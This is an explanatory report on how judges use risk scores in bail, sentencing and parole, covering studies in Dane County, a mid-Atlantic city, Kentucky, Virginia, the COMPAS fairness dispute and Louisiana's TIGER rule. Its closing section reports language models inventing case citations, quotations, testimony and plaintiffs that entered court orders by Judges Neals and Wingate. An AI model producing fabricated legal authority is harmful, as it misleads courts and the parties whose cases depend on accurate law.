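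The other explanation is that bail has little influence on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if released on, for example, low cash bail. A study by Ouss and Stevenson, cited in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), also found that money bail did not change the risk of misconduct among released defendants.

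Any benefit from the PSA was likely small. If it changed about 49 of the 948 decisions and one defendant in twenty responds to bail, it altered the conduct of two or three people. Some of those changes would have been for the worse, because the tool made bail easier for some defendants and harder for others. Defendants whose bail changed might be more responsive to it than average, but even several times as many responses would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

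The comparison may also understate the tool's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA, so she could have learned which facts raised the score and begun to weigh them differently even in cases without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume this did not happen, and they use only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible.

### Would the formula have done better alone?

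As in the earlier example of 2,000 defendants, the trial avoids the selective labels problem because random assignment gives each group about the same number of people who would misbehave if released on a signature bond.

The analysis depends on the PSA affecting defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This is not quite certain in Dane County, because the framework also gave advice on supervision, which the analysis leaves out. Closer supervision could change a defendant's behaviour regardless of bail.

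Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found no significant change in how often the judge imposed needless cash bail, or gave signature bonds to people who then misbehaved, when she had the PSA. They also found no sign that the PSA helped her override the right recommendations.

Comparing the judge with the formula alone is harder, because the formula never decided a case. The comparison depends on the cases in which they disagreed. In the group without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court could see how those people behaved. She also required cash bail from 89 people for whom the formula recommended a signature bond, and no one knows how they would have behaved without it. The researchers can calculate the result twice, once as if the formula was right about all 89 and once as if it was wrong about all of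 them, and the true result lies between the two. The actual method also uses the group with the PSA to narrow this range.

About 5% of the whole sample committed a violent crime. If that rate also held among the 195, the formula was right about 10 of them and the judge about 185, so the formula made 175 more errors. Even if it was right about all 89 others, it would still make 86 more errors than the judge. For any new crime, which 25% committed, the same best-case calculation gives the formula only eight or nine more errors. These figures are rough, because people the formula rated as risky probably misbehaved more often than average. They help explain the published result that the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge on violent crime and missed court dates.

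Much of that gap arises because the formula was stricter than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. When only one person in twenty will commit a violent crime, a formula that recommends cash bail for more than one in three will often recommend it needlessly, however well it ranks people by risk. The comparison also gives needless bail the same weight as a violent crime, which few county officials would do.

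Another problem is that the analysis counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even someone who pays the bail and misbehaves anyway. If bail changes the behavior of only 5% of defendants, many of these "correct" decisions prevented no misbehavior. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what the person would do under each option, but a method that accounted for this would need stronger assumptions.

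They also tested a language model as a replacement for the judge, and it too classified cases less accurately than she did. The analysis is from October 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Judges who overrode a better tool

Angelova and colleagues reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Every judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, from a tool the city had built and tested on its own defendants. The tool recommended detention only for defendants with the highest score for new crime, which was about 16% of cases. For everyone else it recommended release, sometimes with regular check-ins.

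Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. They still paid some attention to the tool, since the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its advice changed from release to detention.

A judge's override rate doesn't measure her skill, because she may accept the tool's ranking but want to release more people than its designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. If more of her 80 than of the tool's 80 missed court or were arrested again, her overrides had made the decisions less accurate.

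Some people with low scores were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released was unknown. The researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that among similar defendants one judge releases 80%, another 90% and a third 98%. The trend in misconduct across these judges suggests what the misconduct rate would be if all of them were released. The researchers repeated this calculation for each score cutoff.

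Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool at the same release rate, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A machine learning model similar to the one in Kleinberg's simulation improved on the city's tool by only another 0.4 points. In the journal version, they again report that 90% of judges did worse and 10% did better.

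One estimate implies, surprisingly, that the defendants judges jailed were less risky than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% missed court or were arrested for a new crime, but the estimated rate if judges had released everyone is only 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the other 17% would need a misconduct rate of about 9% to produce that figure. Judges may really choose that badly, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. At the top of its 95% confidence interval, the jailed defendants' rate would be about 20%, higher than that of the released defendants.

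This uncertainty matters most for the study's claim that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random, a share with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The comparison with the tool is more robust. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and placed limits on what could be true of everyone else.

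Aims other than accuracy don't seem to explain why some judges did worse than the tool. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The weaker judges also didn't seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, because the judges who beat the tool on accuracy tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally.

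The study estimates that automating release decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, a benefit worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would add about 1,950 releases a year and, by its estimate, recover $58 million in earnings and benefits. The $58 million figure depends on very imprecise estimates from Philadelphia and Miami of how detention affects earnings.

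### What did the better judges do differently?

The judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree made no significant difference to which judges beat it. Only a past job in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were 25 percentage points less likely to beat the tool.

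The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10% with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared judges who almost certainly did worse than the tool with all the others. The two groups seem to differ in how they responded to facts that the tool did not use. The reports that judges received also gave the defendant's address, a description of the charge and any warning from the pretrial officer. The weaker judges were harder on people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more lenient towards people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom an officer had noted a specific danger, though both facts did predict misconduct.

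Recent cases also affected the weaker judges more. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, a weaker judge released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants over her next four shifts. The better judges showed no such drop. Release rates then returned to normal, so the drop looks more like a reaction to a shocking case than a lesson about risk.

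In a survey, 28 of the judges rated how much different factors mattered when they decided whether to require money bail. The better judges gave less weight than their colleagues to race and more to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. Both groups gave similar answers about criminal record and charge.

The better judges' decisions fit these answers. At the same risk score, they were 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, and more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim. Angelova and colleagues suggest that judges who rely on money bail misjudge who can pay, so some dangerous people get out and some harmless people stay in jail. But treatment and supervision may have prevented some misconduct, in which case the better judges did better partly by helping defendants after release, not only by predicting what they would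 do.

### How can both studies be right?

In Dane County, the formula alone made more errors than the judge, but in the mid-Atlantic city, nearly all judges made worse decisions than the tool. These findings are compatible because the studies compared different things in very different courts.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | PSA with the county's own framework | Tool built and tested on the city's defendants |
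| Harsher option | Cash bail | Detention |
| Tool recommended it | 36% of cases | 16% of cases |
| Judges' decisions | Cash bail in about 25% of cases | 17% of defendants not released |
| Judge compared with | The same judge without the tool, and the formula at its own cutoff | The tool at the judge's own release rate |
| Hearing | Both lawyers saw the scores when the judge did | Judge usually decided before the hearing, and a prosecutor was almost never there |

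The choice of cutoff alone can determine whether a formula makes more or fewer errors than a judge. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released without bail. A judge demands cash bail from 25 people, including 8 of those 20, so she makes 17 needless demands and misses 12 future offenders, for 29 errors. A formula demands it from 36 people, including 13 of the 20, and makes 23 needless demands and 7 misses, for 30 errors. If the formula instead demanded bail from only the 25 people with the highest scores, and they included 10 of the 20, it would make 15 needless demands and 10 misses, for 25 errors. The formula ranks the defendants better than the judge does, even though it makes more errors than she does when its cutoff selects 36 people.

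In Dane County, the PSA probably ranked defendants by risk only slightly better than judges did, if at all, because its scores did little to distinguish people who missed court from people who came. In the mid-Atlantic city, the scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a much more complex model. Judges there also had less to add, since they typically decided from a written report without speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. A Dane County judge who heard both sides may have learned something useful that the formula didn't include.

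Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city had the tool, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether they would have done even worse without it. The Dane County trial tested the effect of having a tool, but that tool may have been too weak to help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their wider review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Advice without a new prediction in Kentucky

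A tool can influence a judge by giving her new information about a defendant or by recommending a decision. Courts usually introduce the score and the recommendation together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Kentucky introduced them at different times, and Albright used the difference in timing to measure the recommendation's effect.

By March 2011, pretrial officers in Kentucky were scoring defendants by adding up points for factors such as missed court dates, pending cases and the lack of a verified address. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. An officer described each case to a judge by telephone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided within minutes.

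On 8 June 2011 a new law began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from this advice by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk cases, and the calculation of risk stayed the same.

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law only 32% of all defendants had avoided money bail. The state's cutoff of 14 was a policy choice, since matching existing practice would have meant recommending leniency only for scores below 4.

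Judges responded quickly in about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail rose from 31% by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

Some of that rise may still come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To allow for this, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants with 13 points avoided money bail an estimated 6.5 percentage points more often than those with 14. Judges heard a different risk level for each group, and defendants above the line were also more likely to have a previous felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The additional 6.2 percentage points could be the effect of the recommendation.

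People on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so the gap there can be used as a check. It was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges reacted to the label the same way whenever they heard it, these gaps imply that they had already heard it in about 80% of cases before the law. With a correction for the other 20%, the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the upper line. Only 16% of defendants there had avoided money bail before, so the relative increase was 30% to 40%.

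A simpler test has a similar result. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, with no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. The label "low risk" could not have added to what a judge already knew about them. Yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Hausman (2024), whose work Albright cites, found a similar effect in American immigration detention. Release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release people. But the predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

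Albright's study measures what judges did, not whether defendants then missed court or committed crimes. It shows that a recommendation can change bail decisions considerably, but not whether the new decisions were better. The Kentucky advice also pushed decisions in only one direction, whereas the Dane County framework made some harsher and others more lenient. The Dane County changes could therefore have cancelled out in the total even if the framework strongly influenced individual cases.

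### Does a recommendation protect judges from blame?

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shields a judge from blame if a defendant she releases commits a crime. Without one, she takes the blame alone. If state policy advised her not to require money bail, she can point to the legislature. The recommendation gives her this protection even if it adds no information about the defendant.

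The threshold rule shows how this could work. Suppose a judge treats a crime after release as four times as bad for her as needless money bail, so she sets money bail when the risk is above 20%. If the recommendation makes a crime half as bad for her as before, it is only twice as bad as needless bail, and her threshold rises to 33%. She now releases a defendant with a 25% risk without money bail, although no one's estimate of his risk has changed.

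Albright's formal model assumes that judges care only about their reputation. It predicts that a recommendation repeating a risk level judges already know will have no effect if they use it only as information, but will make them more lenient if it also protects them from blame. The Kentucky results match the second prediction.

The findings are also compatible with other motives. The advice came from a law, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for departing from it, even though giving a reason took little effort. The court data don't measure blame. In another version of the abstract, Albright writes more cautiously that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover these motives too.

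Albright cites anecdotes suggesting that fear of blame affects decisions. Judges in New York City reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics stressed that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that a harsh recommendation can have the opposite effect to Kentucky's lenient one, because a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice is more exposed to blame than a judge who has no tool.

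This account also fits the weaker mid-Atlantic judges' reaction to serious violent cases. Angelova and colleagues interpret the reaction as a mental shortcut: a vivid case makes every defendant seem more dangerous. Albright points out that the judges may instead have expected more public attention to their next mistake. Either way, the harsher decisions fell mainly on people the tool recommended releasing.

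Elections offer a more direct test of how public pressure affects judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges who were facing one became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon after the vote. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the tool more closely did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

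## What have risk scores changed in sentencing and parole?

Unlike a bail judge, a sentencing judge must decide what a defendant deserves as well as predict what he will do. Suppose two burglars each have a 40% risk of reoffending. One is 19 and kept watch for older friends, and the other is 40 and planned the burglary. A judge may agree with both predictions and still imprison only the older man because he is more to blame.

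This makes overrides at sentencing hard to interpret. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the law told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge whose overrides led to more misconduct was probably predicting badly. A sentencing judge whose overrides lead to more crime may have misjudged the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and given more weight to blame. A researcher who counts only new crimes cannot tell which. The instruments are also only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine instruments that courts use in sentencing, which had area-under-the-curve values between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

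### Virginia's attempt to free up prison beds

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To make room in its prisons, the state aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. A new sentencing commission built a point scale to identify those with the lowest risk, using the records of 1,500 people, and introduced it statewide in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what judges did with the scale.

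The scale covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. It estimated the risk of a new felony conviction within three years from facts such as criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier jail or prison terms. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended "alternative punishment", usually probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Judges could ignore this recommendation without giving a reason, whereas Kentucky judges had to give one when they departed from the advice on money bail.

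Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper measures the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, as Albright did in Kentucky. The two groups were similar in age, race, offence and recent convictions, but only those below the cutoff got the recommendation. They were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

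Judges diverted 44% of the defendants whom the scale recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it did not. Most of that gap is probably due to differences between the defendants, since people with low scores have shorter records and judges might have diverted many of them anyway.

The researchers then compared sentences before and after July 2002, using defendants the scale did not cover to account for other changes over time. On average, nonviolent offenders were as likely to be incarcerated as before, and for as long, so the scale did not free any prison beds. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores but rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The policy was meant only to make punishment milder, but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning about the defendant.

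The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, even though moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should still have prevented some crime. Most of the other measures and follow-up periods showed no significant change. New felony charges over five to seven years may have fallen slightly, but sentences in that sample also seem to have grown by about 4%, which would reduce crime even if judges were no better at choosing whom to imprison. The journal version concludes that the scale brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

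Its influence also faded over time, which suggests that judges did not find it useful. In a statewide survey, about half of judges said they always or almost always considered the result, while 38% relied primarily on their own experience. One judge told other researchers, "I also don't go to psychics". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline as evidence against the fear that judges will increasingly defer to scores.

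### Youth raises the risk and lowers the blame

Age is among the best predictors of crime, so a court that wanted only to prevent reoffending would imprison mostly young people. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive, give in more easily to peer pressure and often grow out of crime.

Virginia's judges kept to that tradition. When two defendants had the same score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert one under 23 than an older one. The scale still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by about 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative rise in incarceration would have been about 15 points. In terms of the threshold rule, these judges treated the needless imprisonment of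 a 20-year-old as a worse error than that of a 40-year-old.

Stevenson and Doleac infer that earlier studies may have exaggerated how badly judges predict risk. If a researcher assumes that judges care only about risk, a judge who releases a high-risk teenager looks mistaken. To check whether judges were correcting errors in the official score rather than pursuing other goals, the researchers built their own risk score with machine learning. Among defendants with the same official score, the new score did not predict whom the judges diverted. But the new score was also based on recorded facts, so it could not account for a job offer or a supportive family that a judge had heard about in court.

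They found no support for another explanation, that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend. Incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Weak prediction may explain more, since even their best models accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

In the journal version, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also simulate what would have happened if judges had always followed the scale. They report that fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences and reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, reoffending would have risen more.

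A separate scale for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet after its introduction the incarceration rate for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that they could point to a low score if a lenient sentence provoked an outcry. This fits Albright's account of bail in Kentucky, in which a recommendation protects a judge from blame.

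### Can one score be fair to two groups?

Although Virginia's scale did not use race, it rated white defendants as low risk 11 percentage points more often than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Previous imprisonment and unemployment were the two largest causes of the gap.

Statewide, the scale did not measurably change racial differences in sentencing, though the data cannot rule out a moderate increase. In the half of courts where the recommendation made the most difference, black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Both the scores and the judges' decisions contributed to this increase. Among people above the cutoff, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert a black defendant than a white one with a similar score. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) notes that Kentucky judges also rejected recommendations of leniency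 more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. A score's effect on racial equality therefore depends on both its formula and which people judges make exceptions for.

The best-known dispute about race concerned only the formula. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have received a low rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same for both groups, because black and white defendants with that score reoffended at about the same rate. The Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis* was about the use of COMPAS at sentencing.

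Both sides could be right, as an invented example with 100 people in each group shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 40 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| **Reoffending among those rated high risk** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Reoffending among those rated low risk | 20% | 20% |
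| **People who don't reoffend but were rated high risk** | **20 of 60 (33%)** | **10 of 70 (14%)** |
| People who reoffend but were rated low risk | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score meets Northpointe's standard of fairness because "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. But it fails ProPublica's because people in Group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get that label as those in the other group.

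Better software cannot remove the conflict unless it predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and t the share of reoffenders whom the score rates high risk. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

The score correctly flags a share p × t of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − v) / v wrong ones, so the score wrongly flags a share p × t × (1 − v) / v. Dividing this by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate. If v and t are the same in two groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the example, t also differs, at 75% in Group A and 50% in Group B. Researchers proved this result after the COMPAS controversy.

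A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. The choice depends partly on whose position one takes, since a judge needs to know what a score means for the defendant in front of her, while a defendant who will never reoffend has more reason to care how often people like him are labelled high risk.

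The base rates may also be misleading, because the data usually record new arrests or convictions instead of crimes. If police arrest members of Group A more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 40 and 30 comes from policing. A score can then meet Northpointe's standard for arrests while exaggerating how much crime Group A commits. Most validation studies use Northpointe's standard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies of pretrial instruments, in which accuracy was broadly similar across racial groups, though three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. Comparing false positive rates might have given a different result.

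### The instrument that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing in 2010, and courts received it a decade later, early in the pandemic. It was meant to help judges find people who could safely get a sentence other than prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges routinely ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing", and some didn't know they were supposed to use it.

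The tool gave judges little to use because the state's sentencing commission, after years of objections from activists, lawyers and academics, had removed the risk scores and detailed risk figures from what they saw. For defendants at low or high risk, the tool merely encouraged the judge to order "additional information", usually a background report by a probation officer. In many counties that report held nothing a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and in others it already contained a different risk assessment. Preparing the report could also take 60 days, during which a low-risk defendant might sit in jail longer than his eventual sentence required.

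Many judges worried about racial bias or about losing their discretion ("I was elected to be a judge, not a robot"), but these were secondary reasons. Even judges who liked risk assessment dismissed this instrument, and most wanted more data, such as which treatments work for drug users. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence that judges distrust algorithms, and calling it under-reliance would be misleading because the tool gave them so little advice to reject.

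Interviews cannot measure the tool's effect on sentences, but the commission's own early data analysis also found no effect. Pruss, who developed her questions with a group that campaigns against life imprisonment, concludes that states should abandon such tools and spend the money elsewhere. Her evidence supports the narrower criticism that the state could claim to have met its legal duty to adopt a risk tool even though the tool changed nothing.

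### Louisiana's rule that no one can override

In Louisiana, a score can end a prisoner's chance of parole before the parole board considers his case. Under a rule that took effect on 1 August 2024, the board may grant parole only to prisoners whom an approved instrument rates as low risk, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). They must also have avoided major disciplinary offences for three years and completed various courses, and the panel must vote unanimously.

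The board can still refuse parole to a low-risk prisoner, but it cannot release one rated moderate or high. Police officers who use VioGén can likewise override its score only in the stricter direction. For prisoners rated moderate or high, the score is no longer advice, because no person makes the final decision. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica and Verite News in 2025 that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole.

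Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) originally developed the instrument, called TIGER, with a federal grant to decide which prisoners most needed therapy, addiction treatment or job training. The board began to consider the scores in 2018, and a low score could help a prisoner's case. LSU credits one with helping to free Theortric Givens after 44 years in Angola prison. Under the new rule, prisoners with high scores, which were once a reason to give them more help, cannot get a hearing.

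TIGER counts facts such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, most of which a prisoner can't change. It leaves out what he has done in prison. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was serving 20 years on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean record. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, officials told him that his moderate score had made him ineligible. Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record in 2021, when the board could still use its judgment. A warden praised his progress, a board member asked whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

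One success doesn't show that the board makes good release decisions. Under the old system, 22% of people released on parole returned to custody within five years, compared with 40% of those released at the end of their sentences. But the board had chosen the parolees partly for their low risk, and parole officers supervised them after release. The most useful test of the rule would be how often people with moderate scores reoffended after the board released them.

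About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating in 2025, though many were ineligible for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores. It granted parole in about 21% of the hearings it held in 2024, and at that rate 70 hearings would have led to about 15 releases. Before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board granted parole about half the time, and at that rate they would have led to about 34 releases.

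The rule therefore explains only part of a much larger fall. The board paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before, according to a ProPublica follow-up in January 2026. The timing points to other causes. Releases fell from 32 a month in 2023 to about six a month once the rule was in force. Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 71 grants of parole in 2024. If about 30 of those came in the last five months, the board was already granting only about six a month in the seven months before the rule. Grants then rose to 114 in 2025, the rule's first full year. Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. The board also says that more of its cases now involve violent or sexual crimes, because an earlier reform had already released many nonviolent prisoners.

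Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the law, said it would clear out hopeless applications so the board could concentrate on deserving ones. But the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. In Alabama, by contrast, a low-risk rating has little effect on who gets parole, while opposition at the hearing sharply reduces an applicant's chances, according to an ACLU analysis described by Holmes (2026) in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*.

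The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* still contains the low-risk condition and gives the board no power to waive it. Some legal scholars think the condition may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment retroactively, but no court appears to have decided the question. The condition will affect fewer people over time, because the state has abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime after 1 August 2024. In spring 2026 lawmakers passed a bill to restore parole for medical reasons, as Webster and Maldonado (2026) report in *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more*.

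Some prisoners whom the score excludes will still leave early, because the law requires their release once they have earned enough credit for good behaviour. The board can't decide whether they are released, but it now reviews their risk information to set the conditions of their supervision, which is closer to what TIGER's developers intended.

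## What happens when judges use language models for research or drafting?

A language model can write the reasons for a judge's decision, whereas a risk score gives her only a number about one defendant and leaves the reasons to her. The model's advice covers the law as well as the facts, and she can paste it straight into a ruling. Its mistakes are hard to spot because its false sentences include case names, page numbers and quotation marks, just as its true ones do. The invented football match in the West Midlands police file went unnoticed for a similar reason.

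### From a query to a signed order

Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot for decisions in which courts allowed shareholders to sue a company for fraud. The model writes text that is likely to follow such a question, so its answer may include a case that doesn't exist, a real case with an invented quotation, or a real case with its outcome misstated. The clerk copies the answer into a draft, and a colleague checks that the case names appear in a legal database. That check catches only the first kind of error. To find the others, someone has to read the decisions.

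The judge sees the draft last, when it already reads like a finished ruling, and she is likely to focus on whether the argument is convincing. Once the order is on the court's public docket, it binds the parties, and the losing side's lawyers are the last check for errors.

False material can also reach the judge in a lawyer's brief. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after catching police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in his or her appeal against a murder conviction. Invented testimony is harder to check than an invented citation, because the reader has to compare it with the trial record instead of looking up a case in a database.

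### The orders that Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements they denied making, and it quoted words from earlier decisions that did not contain them. It also described courts as refusing to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. This last error was the most serious because the false outcomes supported Neals's decision.

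Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and issued a new one in August with the same result. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers then put an early draft on the docket by mistake, before the usual review and citation check.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar explanation for an order with worse errors. On 20 July 2025 he temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). It also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and cited sworn statements from four people who are not in the case record.

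The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date and refused to put the first version back on the docket. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that his staff had posted an unreviewed draft.

These are the judges' own accounts, and their two letters, sent a day apart, share the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." If the accounts are right, the false text got through because nobody checked it, not because a model's bad argument persuaded either judge. The cases are therefore better evidence of weak procedures than of automation bias in judges.

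Neals has since issued a written ban on generative AI and strengthened his review of drafts, but his chambers already had a spoken ban, which the intern broke. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and has staff attach a printout of each cited case. This should expose a case that doesn't exist, but a wrong quotation will be caught only if someone reads the printout. Someone also has to check the record of the case being decided for invented plaintiffs or witnesses, since the printouts can't reveal them.

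### What the errors cost the parties

The mistakes in New Jersey delayed the CorMedix case by some weeks but did not change the ruling. The mistakes in Mississippi contributed to the plaintiffs losing their protection from the law. Wingate had followed his temporary order with a longer-lasting injunction. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the law can be enforced again while the case continues.

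The appeals judges found that even Wingate's corrected order cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. A local news site had questioned that citation in July 2025. The judges also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent, so they might have overturned the injunction even if AI had not been involved. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and they did not sanction him.

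A client can also lose a case because of a lawyer's use of AI. A federal judge in New York imposed "case-terminating sanctions", which end a case without a full decision on its merits, over false AI-generated citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

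In both withdrawn orders, a party's lawyers found the errors. That check is weaker if the lawyers rely on the same tools as the judge. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

### What may a judge ask a model to do?

In ruling T-323 of 2024, an early decision on the subject, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, in Cartagena, had ordered a health insurer to waive fees for an autistic boy's treatment and had included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in his ruling. The court found no violation of the right to a fair process, because he had used the tool after reaching his decision. It accepted AI as support for judges' work, but not as a substitute for their own reading of the law, assessment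 of the evidence and decision. It also expected judges to disclose their use of AI and verify its output. Colombia's judicial council issued guidelines on AI use that December.

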